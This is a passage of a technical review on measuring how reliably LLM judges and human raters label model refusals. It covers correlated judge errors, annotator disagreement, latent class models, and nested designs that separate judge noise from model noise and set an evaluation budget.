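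*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) gives an example of style affecting a comparison between versions of a model. It measured how often versions of Google's Gemma refused harmless requests, using both phrase matching and LlamaGuard 3. For the fine-tuned versions, LlamaGuard usually found fewer refusals than phrase matching. For the base model, which had no instruction training, it found more (3.2 per cent compared with 0.4). The paper's explanation is that base models don't reliably use the stock refusal phrases. Without human labels, the comparison can't show which judge was more accurate, but it does show that the apparent effect of fine-tuning depends on the judge used.

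Consistent errors distort a comparison less when they affect both sides equally. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, the swap that nearly tripled the unsafe-compliance rate only reduced the difference between two experimental conditions from 11.5 to 9.9 points. The errors may not cancel this way in comparisons between models or temperatures, because response style may change along with behaviour.

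### Why a panel keeps shared errors

Evaluators often try to reduce judge error by taking the majority verdict of several judges. This corrects errors that only one judge makes, but not errors that all the judges share. Suppose three judges are each wrong on 10 per cent of responses. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on only 2.8 per cent. If half of each judge's errors fall on the same responses, perhaps indirect refusals that all three read as compliance, and the rest are independent, the majority is wrong on 5.8 per cent. Adding more judges with the same weakness can never bring that below 5 per cent.

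Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measure this using the effective number of judges:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. n_eff equals n when the errors are uncorrelated and 1 when they are perfectly correlated. On 300 pairs of responses from a safety dataset, the errors of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had a correlation of 0.60, so the three judges provided about as much information as 1.4 independent judges. Their majority vote picked the safer response 68 per cent of the time, while a single judge averaged 71 per cent. With only 300 pairs, that gap could be chance, but there is no sign that voting helped. On a general benchmark, errors correlated about as strongly between models from different companies as among three of Google's Gemini models.

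As a panel grows, n_eff approaches 1/ρ, which limits what extra judges can add. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* found a correlation of 0.39 on the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, which gives a limit of about 2.6. n_eff was 2.0 with the first five judges and 2.2 with all nine. The panel was right on 72.0 per cent of items, hardly better than its best member at 71.8 per cent and well below the roughly 94 per cent predicted by a simulation with independent errors. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9 per cent of the time. Giving better judges more weight recovered at most 11 per cent of the shortfall, because no weighting can produce the right answer when no judge voted for it.

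Judges with different weaknesses make a better panel. Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six frontier models, which raised the panel's effective number of judges from 2.0 to 3.1 and its accuracy on the safety pairs from 67 to 71 per cent. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant built a three-judge panel partly by pairing judges with opposite biases. Superficial wording affected it less than their other panels, but apologies still had an effect. Some responses seem to mislead almost any safety judge. Schwinn and colleagues found that, on responses that three of their four judges had got wrong, the remaining judge's accuracy fell from 59 to 30 per cent in one case and from 54 to 17 per cent in another.

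Small checks of refusal panels suggest that their remaining errors can lean heavily toward labeling responses as refusals. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), two judges agreed with each other on 89 of 100 mostly difficult responses. A human reader disagreed with them on 8 of those 89, and in 7 of the 8 the judges had labeled a refusal where the reader saw compliance. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) compares a panel of three judges with human labels on 50 responses. In all five disagreements, the panel labeled the response a refusal and most of the human labelers did not. Errors in this direction can hide real compliance and make a model look more consistent than it is. In three of the five cases, one judge, WildGuard, agreed with the human majority but was outvoted. The human labelers also split two to one on all five, so the right label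 was not obvious.

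## How reliable are the human labels used to check judges?

Evaluators usually measure a judge's error rates by comparing its verdicts with human labels, but people also disagree about refusals. Evaluators commonly treat the majority label as correct and the others as mistakes. Many of these minority labels aren't mistakes, and the ones that are can badly distort a judge's measured error rates.

### Why people disagree

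*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three causes of disagreement over safety labels. People may misunderstand the task or do it carelessly, the instructions may not settle the case, or people may hold different views about what is harmful. Training and checking should reduce careless labels, and clearer instructions should help with unsettled cases, but neither will remove differences in values.

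The researchers looked for all three in DICES, a dataset in which 123 people rated the safety of a chatbot's responses in the same 350 conversations. Some raters marked safe responses as unsafe because the user had said something harmful. Others marked responses as unsafe for changing the subject instead of refusing. Experts had labelled these deflections safe, but the policy was unclear about them. Groups of raters also differed. For example, most college-educated raters called one response unsafe, apparently because its suggestion of tea for a cough could be read as medical advice, while most raters with less schooling called it safe.

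Only slips are noise in the ordinary sense, and a vote among several people will remove most of them. Slips can be common in paid labelling. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, asked crowdworkers to identify themes in recorded conversations and included check questions on which most earlier workers had agreed. The workers failed 11.6 per cent of these checks. A misunderstanding is harder to remove because it repeats. For example, a rater who thinks the task is to judge the user will make the same mistake in every conversation.

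Knowing who labelled a dataset also helps to predict differences of view, but only a little. In Li, Mire and colleagues' *PluriHarms* (2026), 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts. They disagreed most about prompts in the middle and upper part of the range. The raters' backgrounds and values explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in ratings, compared with 27 per cent for the content of the prompts.

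### When is a response "really" a refusal?

Two recent studies define refusal so differently that the same response can get opposite labels. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026), which tests whether compressing a model's working memory weakens its refusals, counts any usable harmful help as compliance and everything else as refusal. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* counts a response as a refusal only if it declines the central request, which excludes attempts that come with warnings and statements that the request is impossible.

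Suppose a user asks how to break into a neighbour's house, and the model willingly writes a paragraph too vague to help anyone. This is a refusal under the first definition, which depends on whether the user got harmful help, but compliance under the second, which depends on whether the model tried to give it. Both definitions are reasonable, but if the model gives that answer on half its tries and declines outright on the rest, its behaviour doesn't vary at all under the first and varies as much as possible under the second.

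Whether a response is a refusal depends on the stated definition, and so do a judge's sensitivity and false-refusal rate. A blunt "I can't help with that" is a refusal under any sensible definition. But if careful readers applying the same definition still disagree about a response, the definition has a gap, and counting the judge's verdict as an error would attribute that gap to the judge.

Some conflicts disappear when evaluators label refusal and harm separately. *CourtGuard* (2026) examined disagreements with the labels in WildGuard, a widely used safety dataset, and linked many of them to responses that refuse and then comply. A single safe-or-unsafe verdict can't record that such a response is both a refusal and harmful, as WildGuard's labels can.

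Clearer instructions can also help. *HarmPot* (2024) had three people rate the potential of social media posts to cause harm. Agreement rose from 0.25 to 0.53 on a chance-corrected scale after the researchers clarified the guidelines and reorganised overlapping categories. The new categories may have made the task easier, so the clearer wording may not explain all of the increase. The researchers chose not to push for more agreement and decided to release each person's labels separately.

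### How often people agree

People seem to agree more about refusal than about harm. For the test set in *WildGuard* (2024), three people labeled each response for both, and kappa was 0.72 for refusal and 0.50 for harm. Kappa also depends on the mix of labels, so the gap may not be entirely due to harm being harder to judge. Other studies report even higher agreement on refusal, including *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), which classifies the ways models decline requests. However, *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) found high agreement on harm, using a five-point scale.

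| Source | Raters and sample | Question | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *WildGuard*, 2024 | 3 people, 1,725 prompt–response pairs | Is the response a refusal? | Fleiss' kappa 0.72 |
| | | Is the response harmful? | Fleiss' kappa 0.50 |
| | | Is the prompt harmful? | Fleiss' kappa 0.55 |
| *SORRY-Bench*, 2024 | 6 people, 100 responses | Refusal or compliance? | 90.5% on average, described as Cohen's kappa |
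| *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*, 2025 | 17 people | How harmful is the response? | Krippendorff's alpha 0.80 |
| *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, 2026 | 3 authors, 50 responses | Is the response a refusal? | Fleiss' kappa 0.70 |
| *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, 2026 | 2 people, 200 responses | Refusal or compliance? | Cohen's kappa 0.89 |
| *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, 2026 | 2 authors, 100 responses | Did the model comply? | Cohen's kappa 1.00 |

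The perfect score is weaker evidence of reliability than it looks, because both raters helped write the paper. People who write a definition together also share an understanding of the cases it leaves out, so outsiders using the same text might agree less. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*, the most common disagreement was over whether a response was a complete refusal or a harmless reply that engaged with the request.

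A judge's score also depends on how the evaluator handles disputed responses. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, a classifier matched the human labels on 96.3 per cent of the responses that people agreed on, but on only 89.5 per cent when the researchers included disputed responses and used majority labels. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, the panel's five disagreements with people were all among the 11 responses on which people had disagreed with each other. Leaving out disputed responses removes the cases most likely to distort a flip count.

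A judge's verdicts may also vary on the responses that people disagree about. *CompOrca* (2026) ran a judge five times on each example in a training dataset to check whether the response complied with its instructions. When all five verdicts matched, they agreed with human labels about 97 per cent of the time. When one of the five was "non-compliant", the majority verdict agreed with human labels only 45 per cent of the time, and when two were, only 40 per cent.

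### Two studies of mental-health responses

Raters can agree closely because they share a rule, even if the rule is wrong. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* (Reese, Haimes and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on replies to users who described delusions or hallucinations. Psychologists and psychiatrists helped write seven yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the reply validated the delusion. Two people without clinical training applied the criteria to 64 replies, making 448 judgments each. They agreed with a kappa of 0.80 and settled the remaining disagreements by discussion.

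Against that consensus, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored a kappa of 0.75, Qwen 0.68 and Kimi 0.56. A majority vote of the three scored 0.74, no better than Gemini alone. Scores varied widely between criteria. Gemini matched the consensus perfectly on whether a reply failed to suggest professional help, which is easy to check. The majority vote scored only 0.34 on whether a reply embellished the delusion.

Under one criterion, a reply scores lower if it questions a delusion, but the paper also cites guidance that clinicians should encourage patients to re-evaluate their beliefs. Even if two raters applied the criterion identically and a judge matched them both, a clinician could reject the result.

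Psychiatrists can also disagree with one another. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 replies on eight five-point scales, after a 90-minute session to align their standards. The intraclass correlation, which estimates the share of variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the replies, was between 0.09 and 0.30. Five-point scales leave more room for disagreement than yes-or-no questions, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the kappa of 0.80.

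Reliability was lowest for whether replies were clear about the limits of an AI system. One psychiatrist gave 92 per cent of them a 2 out of 5 because they didn't explicitly say that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. Another thought it was enough for a reply to suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy. Of the 170 replies that this psychiatrist gave a 4, the stricter one gave 163 a 2. A third opinion or an average can't settle this disagreement, because each psychiatrist consistently applied their own standard.

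### The ten-language exercise

*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) compared a language-model judge with human annotators in ten languages. Government institutes tested two open models on topics including privacy, crime and copyright. The human and automated labels differed in 18.9 per cent of cases in Japanese, 15.0 in Telugu, 10.6 in Mandarin, 8.9 in Farsi, 8.3 in French and 6.7 in Korean. In the other four languages they differed in no more than 5 per cent.

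The judge and the human labellers disagreed most often over responses that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information, which the judge often accepted. In Farsi, the judge missed refusals unless they came at the start of the response. In Kiswahili, it labelled more responses as refusals than people did.

The Japanese team published full counts for 800 responses. Its annotators labelled 376 of them as acceptable refusals, and the judge identified only 217 of those, or 58 per cent. The judge never labelled a response as a refusal when the annotators had not.

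These counts may make the judge look more accurate than it is, because the annotators could see its verdicts. They overturned 218 of the 531 verdicts of "acceptable, not a refusal", but none of the other 269. The judge may have reported refusals and unacceptable answers only when they were obvious, or the annotators may have accepted some verdicts they would not have reached alone. Only blind relabelling could distinguish these explanations, and the Japanese team recommends blind annotation in future.

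The joint testing exercise reports other weaknesses in its human labels. Most languages had few reviewers and little cross-checking, and the Farsi observations came from one person. Four Korean reviewers often disagreed, and sometimes a reviewer changed a label on a second reading. The Cantonese annotator doubted the guidelines but followed them. The guidelines required an "acceptable" label for a response that explained how to make fake videos of a public figure, because the response included a warning.

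### How mistakes in the reference change a judge's score

Suppose a calibration set contains 950 refusals and 50 compliances, and a human rater mislabels 2 per cent of each. The rater will label 68 responses as compliances, of which 49 are real compliances and 19 are refusals. A perfect judge will label those 19 as refusals, so it will appear to misclassify 19 of the 68 compliances, or 28 per cent.

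| Judge | True sensitivity | True false-refusal rate | Measured sensitivity | Measured false-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never wrong | 1.00 | 0 | 0.999 | 0.28 |
| Wrong on 2%, independently of the rater | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.29 |
| Wrong on the same 2% as the rater | 0.98 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0 |

A judge that shares all of the rater's mistakes gets a perfect score and ranks above a judge that makes no mistakes. The distortion is worse when compliances are rare. If the set held 500 refusals and 500 compliances, the measured false-refusal rate of the judge that makes no mistakes would be only 2 per cent.

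### Blinding, double labelling and adjudication

Showing raters a judge's verdict can easily lead them to repeat the judge's mistakes. Schroeder and colleagues tested this with 410 annotators, some of whom saw labels suggested by a language model. The suggestions didn't save time, but the annotators adopted many of them, and the models' measured performance rose significantly when the researchers used the resulting labels as the reference.

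Raters should also not know which model or experimental condition produced a response. A rater who expects high temperature to weaken refusals may label a hedged high-temperature answer as compliance. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* shuffled its responses and hid the model, condition and classifier's label from raters. Two people labelled each response independently and agreed on 95 per cent of them. The classifier matched the adjudicated labels on 94 per cent but missed 9 per cent of the compliances.

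Double labelling catches most slips and leaves few responses to adjudicate. If two people independently mislabel 2 per cent of 1,000 responses, they will on average disagree on about 39 and make the same mistake on fewer than one. An adjudicator who resolves those 39 can remove nearly all the slips. This doesn't work for a misunderstanding that both people share, because they will agree on the wrong label. Kadadekar's audit of refusal flips used a single reviewer, so it can't measure disagreement between reviewers.

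A judge's verdict can still be useful after people have committed to their own labels. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), which labels texts by traits of their speakers, shows people the model's output only after they have recorded their own labels, and the model found some examples that they had missed. Evaluators should keep the original labels, though, and also review some of the responses where the person and the judge agreed, because rechecking only the disagreements would miss the mistakes that both made.

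### Working without a reference label

Evaluators can also estimate error rates without treating anyone's labels as correct. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a model that estimates each rater's error rates and the true labels together. A rater can be a person or an automated judge. The procedure usually starts from the majority label for each response and counts how often each rater disagrees with it. It then recalculates the probability of each true label, giving more weight to raters who seem reliable, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing much.

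Medical researchers use latent class models for the same problem when no test for a disease is certain. With two categories and independent errors, the two approaches share one formula. Let v_j be 1 if rater j reports a refusal and 0 otherwise, let p be the true refusal rate, and let s_j and f_j be that rater's sensitivity and false-refusal rate. The probability of a set of verdicts is

P(v_1, …, v_J) = p ∏_j s_j^(v_j) (1 − s_j)^(1 − v_j) + (1 − p) ∏_j f_j^(v_j) (1 − f_j)^(1 − v_j)

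For example, suppose 95 per cent of responses are refusals and three raters each have s = 0.95 and f = 0.10. If one rater reports a refusal and the other two report compliance, a majority vote would record compliance, even though there is a 36 per cent chance that the response is a refusal.

At least three raters are needed if nothing else is known. Three raters can produce eight patterns of verdicts, which give seven independent frequencies for seven unknowns (p, three values of s and three of f). Two raters give only three independent frequencies for five unknowns. Even with three raters, the formula would fit equally well if "refusal" and "compliance" were swapped, so the analyst also needs an assumption, such as that the raters are right more often than wrong.

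The formula multiplies the raters' probabilities together, which is valid only if their errors are independent once the true label is fixed. Suppose a model always refuses, but words 5 per cent of its refusals indirectly, and three judges all label those as compliance. Because the judges never disagree, the method estimates that they are perfect and that the model complies 5 per cent of the time. It has separated direct refusals from indirect ones, so it would count every switch between them as model noise, even though the model refused both times.

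Medical tests have the same weakness. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* explains that tests may err together because they measure the same substance, or because they all work less well on some stages of a disease. Ignoring these shared errors biases estimates of both the tests' accuracy and the disease's prevalence. The assumption that errors are independent looks hard to defend for language-model judges. Hossain and colleagues found that three leading models from different companies all made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

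Statisticians can add terms for shared errors, but the verdicts may not contain enough information to estimate them. Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021), in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*, point out that the extra unknowns can leave no unique solution. In simulations, Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, got much better estimates when they specified which tests erred together. Without that information, their method did reasonably well if only people with the disease were affected by shared errors, but it often failed to reach a solution when the pattern was more complex.

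Partial compliance causes a separate problem. *AGORA* (2026) notes that Dawid and Skene's model sorts items into distinct classes, so it is the wrong model if quality varies continuously. Responses that range from useless hints to full instructions may not divide neatly into two classes, even if every rater errs independently.

The method should work better with raters with different weaknesses, such as a person, a trained classifier and a prompted model. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find errors that judges share. Human labels can be used for this set if the raters worked blind, but evaluators should mark disputed cases instead of forcing an answer.

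## Which experimental design separates judge noise from model noise?

An evaluator can separate random judge error from differences between responses by sampling several responses to each prompt and having the judge assess each response several times, in separate calls. This is a nested design, because each verdict belongs to one response and each response belongs to one prompt.

Pairwise disagreement, B, compares verdicts on different responses to the same prompt. The repeated readings also give W, the chance that two verdicts on the same response differ.

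Suppose a model answers one prompt three times and the judge reads each answer three times:

| Response | Verdicts |
|---|---|
| 1 | refusal, refusal, refusal |
| 2 | refusal, refusal, compliance |
| 3 | compliance, compliance, compliance |

Of the 9 pairs of verdicts on the same response, 2 differ, so W = 2/9, or 0.22. Of the 27 pairs of verdicts on different responses, 18 differ, so B = 18/27, or 0.67. One prompt gives only a rough estimate, so the evaluator averages B and W over all the prompts.

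### Why subtracting W works

For a given response, let q be the chance that the judge calls it a refusal. A blunt refusal might have a q of 0.99 and a hedged one 0.6. If each verdict counts as 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, the law of total variance splits the variance of the verdicts on one prompt into two parts:

Var(verdict) = Var(q) + E[q(1 − q)]

Var(q) is the variation in q across responses. E[q(1 − q)] is the average randomness that remains when the text is fixed.

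Both B and W follow from this equation. Two independent verdicts on the same response differ with probability 2q(1 − q), so W = 2E[q(1 − q)]. Verdicts on two different responses differ with probability 2r(1 − r), where r is the average of q. That is twice the total variance, so

B − W = 2Var(q)

W therefore measures random judge error, and B − W measures how much the judge's average verdict varies from one response to another. The calculation does not use ground-truth labels.

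If B is 10 per cent and W is 4 per cent, random judge error accounts for 4 of the 10 points. The other 6 come from differences between the response texts.

*RAR^2* (2026) uses this decomposition to find unreliable scores before they enter a model's training, and proves that one verdict per response isn't enough to separate the two parts. With a single verdict, the data determine only the total variance, so any split fits equally well. The decomposition also holds for more than two labels, so it works with a separate category for partial compliance. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (Feng, Meng and colleagues, 2026) proves the general version for a judge that reads the same item under differently worded instructions.

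Evaluators should count pairs of verdicts, as in the example, rather than compare each response's average verdict. An average of K verdicts still contains 1/K of the random error, which makes the responses look more different than they are. Feng and colleagues tested this by giving a judge identical inputs under different labels, so the true difference was zero. With two calls per input, comparing averages gave 0.041, while the pair method gave −0.005. Small negative results like this are normal, and replacing them with zero before averaging over prompts would push the average up.

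### The repeats have to be real

*Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) had nine judges score the same answers three times each. At first, 99.8 per cent of the repeats were byte-identical. The request gateway had stored the first reply and was sending it again, so the judges looked almost perfectly consistent.

This kind of caching would make a flip study overstate model noise. Two different responses usually have different texts, so the judge still scores each one and B stays at 10 per cent. W falls to zero because the repeated calls never reach the judge. The evaluator would then attribute all 10 points to the responses instead of 6.

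Anand noticed the problem because the logs included an identifier for each reply. Comparing the replies themselves is less reliable when the judge answers in one word, since two real calls will often return the same word. Caching can also affect the model under test, where it would hide real flips.

### What B − W still contains

B − W includes any difference between texts that changes the judge's reading, even if the model's behaviour is the same, so it is not a measure of model noise.

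Suppose a model always refuses but words 5 per cent of its refusals indirectly. The judge labels an indirect refusal correctly 40 per cent of the time and a direct refusal correctly every time. B is then 5.8 per cent and W is 2.4 per cent. The difference of 3.4 percentage points is all judge noise, because the model never complied.

Setting the judge's temperature to zero would make this worse. The judge would label every indirect refusal as compliance, so W would fall to zero while B and B − W both rose to 9.5 per cent. An evaluator who saw a W of zero might easily trust the judge and attribute the variation to the model.

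Feng and colleagues observed a similar shift in a real judge, Qwen3.6 27B. Lowering its temperature from 1 to 0 cut the disagreement between repeated calls from 0.354 to 0.006, while the effect of rewording its instructions rose from 0.011 to 0.054. In *RAR^2*, greedy decoding also made a judge steadier but lowered its agreement with experts by more than 15 per cent.

B − W can also be too low. If the judge's chance of error depends only on whether the response is a refusal, then

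B − W = (s − f)² × true disagreement

where s is the judge's sensitivity and f its false-refusal rate. With s = 0.98 and f = 0.35, the multiplier is 0.40. A model that refuses a prompt half the time has a true disagreement of 50 per cent, but B − W would be only 20 per cent, because the judge misreads so many compliances as refusals.

### Adding human labels

Only a check against reference labels can show how much of B − W is model noise. The evaluator draws pairs of responses to the same prompt and splits the pairs into two groups by whether the judge's majority verdicts on the two responses differ. People then label a sample from each group blind, seeing one response at a time in random order.

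Suppose an evaluator draws one pair from each of 1,000 prompts:

| Judge's record | Pairs | Pairs people label | Real flips they find | Estimated real flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip | 70 | 70 | 49 | 49 |
| No flip | 930 | 200 | 4 | 19 |
| Total | 1,000 | 270 | 53 | 68 |

The judge's flip rate of 7 per cent is close to the estimated true rate of 6.8 per cent, but 21 of its 70 flips are false, and it missed about 19 real ones. An evaluator who checked only the recorded flips would estimate the true rate at 4.9 per cent.

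The estimate of missed flips is the least certain number in the table. Finding 4 in 200 is compatible with a true rate of about 0.5 to 5 per cent, or between 5 and 47 missed flips. Human error could even account for all four, because if people mislabel 1 per cent of responses at random, about 2 per cent of steady pairs will look like flips. Extra labelling should therefore go to the pairs with no recorded flip, and a second person should check any flips the first labeller finds there.

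Studies often use only part of this design. Larsen's comparison of two judges, for example, had no repeated verdicts or human labels. Larsen calls it a sensitivity analysis, not a separation of model and judge variation.

### How to spend a budget

More responses and more verdicts both cost money, and they don't help equally. If a model gives R responses to a prompt and the judge reads each one K times, the variance of the estimated refusal rate for that prompt is

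σ_R² / R + σ_J² / (RK)

Here σ_R² = (B − W)/2 is the response variance and σ_J² = W/2 is the judge variance. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman et al., 2026) derives a fuller version with terms for prompts and differences between judges. Adding a response reduces both parts of the variance, while adding a verdict on an existing response reduces only the judge's part.

If a response costs c_R and a verdict costs c_J, the total cost per prompt is R(c_R + K c_J). Multiplying the variance by the cost removes R and leaves

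(σ_R² + σ_J² / K)(c_R + K c_J)

This is smallest when

K = √( (c_R / c_J) × (σ_J² / σ_R²) )

If B is 10 per cent and W is 4 per cent, the response variance is 0.03 and the judge variance is 0.02. If a response costs six times as much as a verdict, the best number of verdicts per response is √(6 × 0.02/0.03) = 2.

| Verdicts per response | Cost per response, in verdicts | Variance at the same total budget |
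|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 9% above the minimum |
| 2 | 8 | minimum |
| 3 | 9 | 3% above |
| 5 | 11 | 17% above |
| 10 | 16 | 60% above |

The exact choice matters little near the minimum, but ten verdicts per response would waste much of the budget.

If a verdict costs as much as a response, the formula gives 0.8, so one verdict is best. Such costs are probably common in refusal tests, because many refusals are only a sentence or two long, while the judge has to read its instructions, the prompt and the response. Repeated verdicts make more sense when responses are expensive, for example when an AI agent works on a task for an hour.

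However, one verdict per response gives no estimate of W, so the evaluator can first run a pilot with two verdicts per response. With 500 prompts and two responses to each, the pilot needs 2,000 verdicts. If W is 4 per cent and B is 10 per cent, the standard error is about 0.6 percentage points for W and at most 1.3 for B. The evaluator can then put the estimates of W and B into the formula to choose K for the main study.

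The formula is designed for an average refusal rate. If a developer needs to know whether one particular response complied, majority voting on that response may be worthwhile. For an average over a whole benchmark, Zhu and colleagues show that a fixed number of responses gives the most precise estimate when each one answers a different prompt. A flip study can't use that design because it needs at least two responses per prompt.

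### Results from outside safety

*Office Comprehension Benchmark* (Shaik, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) used a nested design to test how well chatbots understand Word, Excel and PowerPoint files. Each chatbot answered each of 120 questions three times. A panel of three language models then graded every response three times against a list of claims that a correct answer should contain.

| Chatbot | Standard deviation between responses | Standard deviation between gradings |
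|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 0.45 points | 0.15 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.25 points | 0.15 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.37 points | 0.18 points |

Shaik and colleagues describe the response variance as 1.6 to 3.1 times the judge variance. Their columns are labeled "Var" but contain standard deviations, so the actual variance ratio is about 2.6 to 9.6. This matters when using their results in the budget formula, which needs variances. With either ratio, their advice to collect more responses rather than regrade the same ones is sound for this benchmark.

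Judge noise is likely to be relatively larger in a refusal study than in the Office test. In the Office test, judges gave verdicts on about 45 claims per response, so many of their random errors cancelled out, whereas a refusal judge usually gives one verdict per response. The panel's majority vote also removed some errors before the researchers measured anything.

The relative size of judge noise and model noise differed between two tests of AI agents. In *EVA-Bench* (2026), which tests voice agents, scores varied more between trials than between repeated judgings in all 16 combinations of model and measure. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), which tests agents that work with images and software tools, found the two kinds of variation about equal. Complete reruns had standard deviations of 1.21 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.70 for Kimi 2.6, compared with 0.95 and 0.79 for rejudging fixed records of the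 agents' work.

The rerun figures in *MM-ToolSandBox* include judge noise, because the judge also assessed each new run. Judge noise could therefore explain all of the variation between Kimi's runs. These estimates are rough because they come from only three runs of each kind. Neither source of noise changed the models' ranking in the repeated runs. Still, an evaluator can't safely assume that the ratio from another benchmark applies to their own.

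### What a second judge adds

With one judge, B − W includes all of that judge's blind spots. A second judge can reveal some of them through the same kind of subtraction. Let W₂ be the chance that two judges disagree about the same response, and B₂ the chance that they disagree when each reads a different response to the same prompt. Then

B₂ − W₂ = 2Cov(q₁, q₂)

where q₁ and q₂ are the two judges' chances of calling a response a refusal. The covariance counts only differences between texts that move both judges in the same direction.

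Suppose B − W is 6 per cent for each judge, B₂ is 10 per cent and W₂ is 6 per cent. The judges then share B₂ − W₂, which is 4 of the 6 points. The other 2 points come from reactions they don't share, which may be one judge's consistent errors or real flips that the other judge missed. The shared 4 points can include mistakes that both judges make, so a second judge reduces the uncertainty but doesn't replace human labels.

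Generalizability theory extends this approach to any number of sources of variation. Lee Cronbach and colleagues set it out in 1972 for educational and psychological tests, where scores depend on the questions and the examiner as well as the person tested. A first study estimates how much variance comes from each source, such as prompts, judges and repeated verdicts, and from combinations of them. The researcher then uses those estimates to predict how precise other designs would be.

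*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on language-model ratings, lists limits of the method. The method assumes that equal steps on the scale mean equal differences, it describes groups rather than individual judges, and its estimates are imprecise when a source of variation has few members. A study with three judges, for example, has only three examples for estimating how much judges differ.

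### How much judges differ

In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) applied the theory to AILuminate, a safety benchmark on which 94 per cent of responses were safe. Three judges assessed 141 responses from four models, using several versions of the instructions. Differences in the judges' overall strictness accounted for 43.8 per cent of the variance in the average safety score. Their disagreements about particular responses accounted for another 16.7 per cent, and variation across repeated verdicts for less than 0.5 per cent.

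The judges could still have been inconsistent on single responses despite that last figure, because random errors largely cancel in an average over hundreds of verdicts. Messing notes that these errors were a large part of the variance for single responses, which flip counts depend on. The 43.8 per cent is also a poor guide to flips, because a judge that is equally strict with every response shifts the refusal rate without making one response look different from another. The 16.7 per cent is more relevant, because a judge that reacts unusually to particular responses can create or hide flips.

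For average scores, using three judges and three versions of the instructions cut the projected standard error by 49 per cent at nine times the original cost. Expanding to five versions and eight repeats cut it by only another 5 per cent and raised the cost to 120 times the original.

Other studies also found that changing the judge usually matters more than rerunning it. For *MÖVE*, a German benchmark for public administration, Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-4o mini as a judge ten times on 200 samples per task, then compared it with two other judges. The standard deviation between judges was two to four times that between runs, even though GPT-4o mini still varied at temperature zero with a fixed seed. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), switching judge models changed leniency by up to 56.1 percentage points on a task of marking answers right or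 wrong.

### Why more prompts don't settle disputes between judges

Two judges may disagree about which of two models is steadier because only one judge misclassifies indirect refusals. Testing the models on 10,000 prompts instead of 100 would make each judge's comparison more precise, but the judges would still disagree.

Anand measured this effect in quality scores, using about 350,000 judgments of 42 systems. Each system was a model with a particular set of instructions. When two systems answer the same prompts and the same judges score them, the error variance for each system's average is

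σ_si² / n_i + σ_sj² / n_j + σ_sij² / (n_i n_j) + σ_e² / (n_i n_j n_r)

The numbers of prompts, judges and repeats are n_i, n_j and n_r. The term σ_sj² is the variance from judges disagreeing about which systems are better. It is divided only by the number of judges, so adding prompts can't reduce it. With one judge and unlimited prompts, reliability can never exceed

σ_s² / (σ_s² + σ_sj²)

where σ_s² is the variance between systems that the judges agree on. A reliability of 1 would mean that all the variation in average scores reflected those differences, and researchers often treat 0.8 as acceptable.

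This ceiling depends heavily on which judges the researcher includes. Anand's full panel of nine contained a deliberately weak judge, an outdated one and a duplicate. Anand bases the main conclusions on the six current judges.

| Test set | Ceiling, nine judges | Ceiling, six judges | Judges needed for 0.8, from nine | Judges needed for 0.8, from six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 0.798 | 25 | 5 |
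| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 0.829 | 7 | 3 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 0.918 | 2 | 1 |
| Anand's own set | 0.746 | 0.929 | 2 | 1 |

(The numbers of judges needed assume 30 prompts and three repeats.)

The scoring method also affects judge noise. Replacing a general 0-to-5 scale with MT-Bench's own instructions, scale and reference answers raised the ceiling from 0.623 to 0.798 on matched material and cut the number of judges needed from 18 to 3. Asking judges to pick the better of two answers raised the ceiling to 0.986 in a smaller test, though a system won 8.6 points more often when its answer came first. Refusal judges usually read one response at a time, so judge noise probably affects them more than judges that compare answers.

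Anand also compared ways to divide a fixed number of judge calls. For every total tried, the best design ran each judge once per prompt and used the remaining calls to add prompts and judges. On MT-Bench, for example, the best use of 120 calls was 30 prompts, four judges and one run.

Higher reliability doesn't guarantee that the scores are right. On a set of news summaries with expert ratings, moving from one judge and 10 articles to nine judges and 50 articles raised reliability from 0.71 to 0.96, but raised the rank correlation with the expert ratings only from 0.60 to 0.71.

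### Rotating the judges

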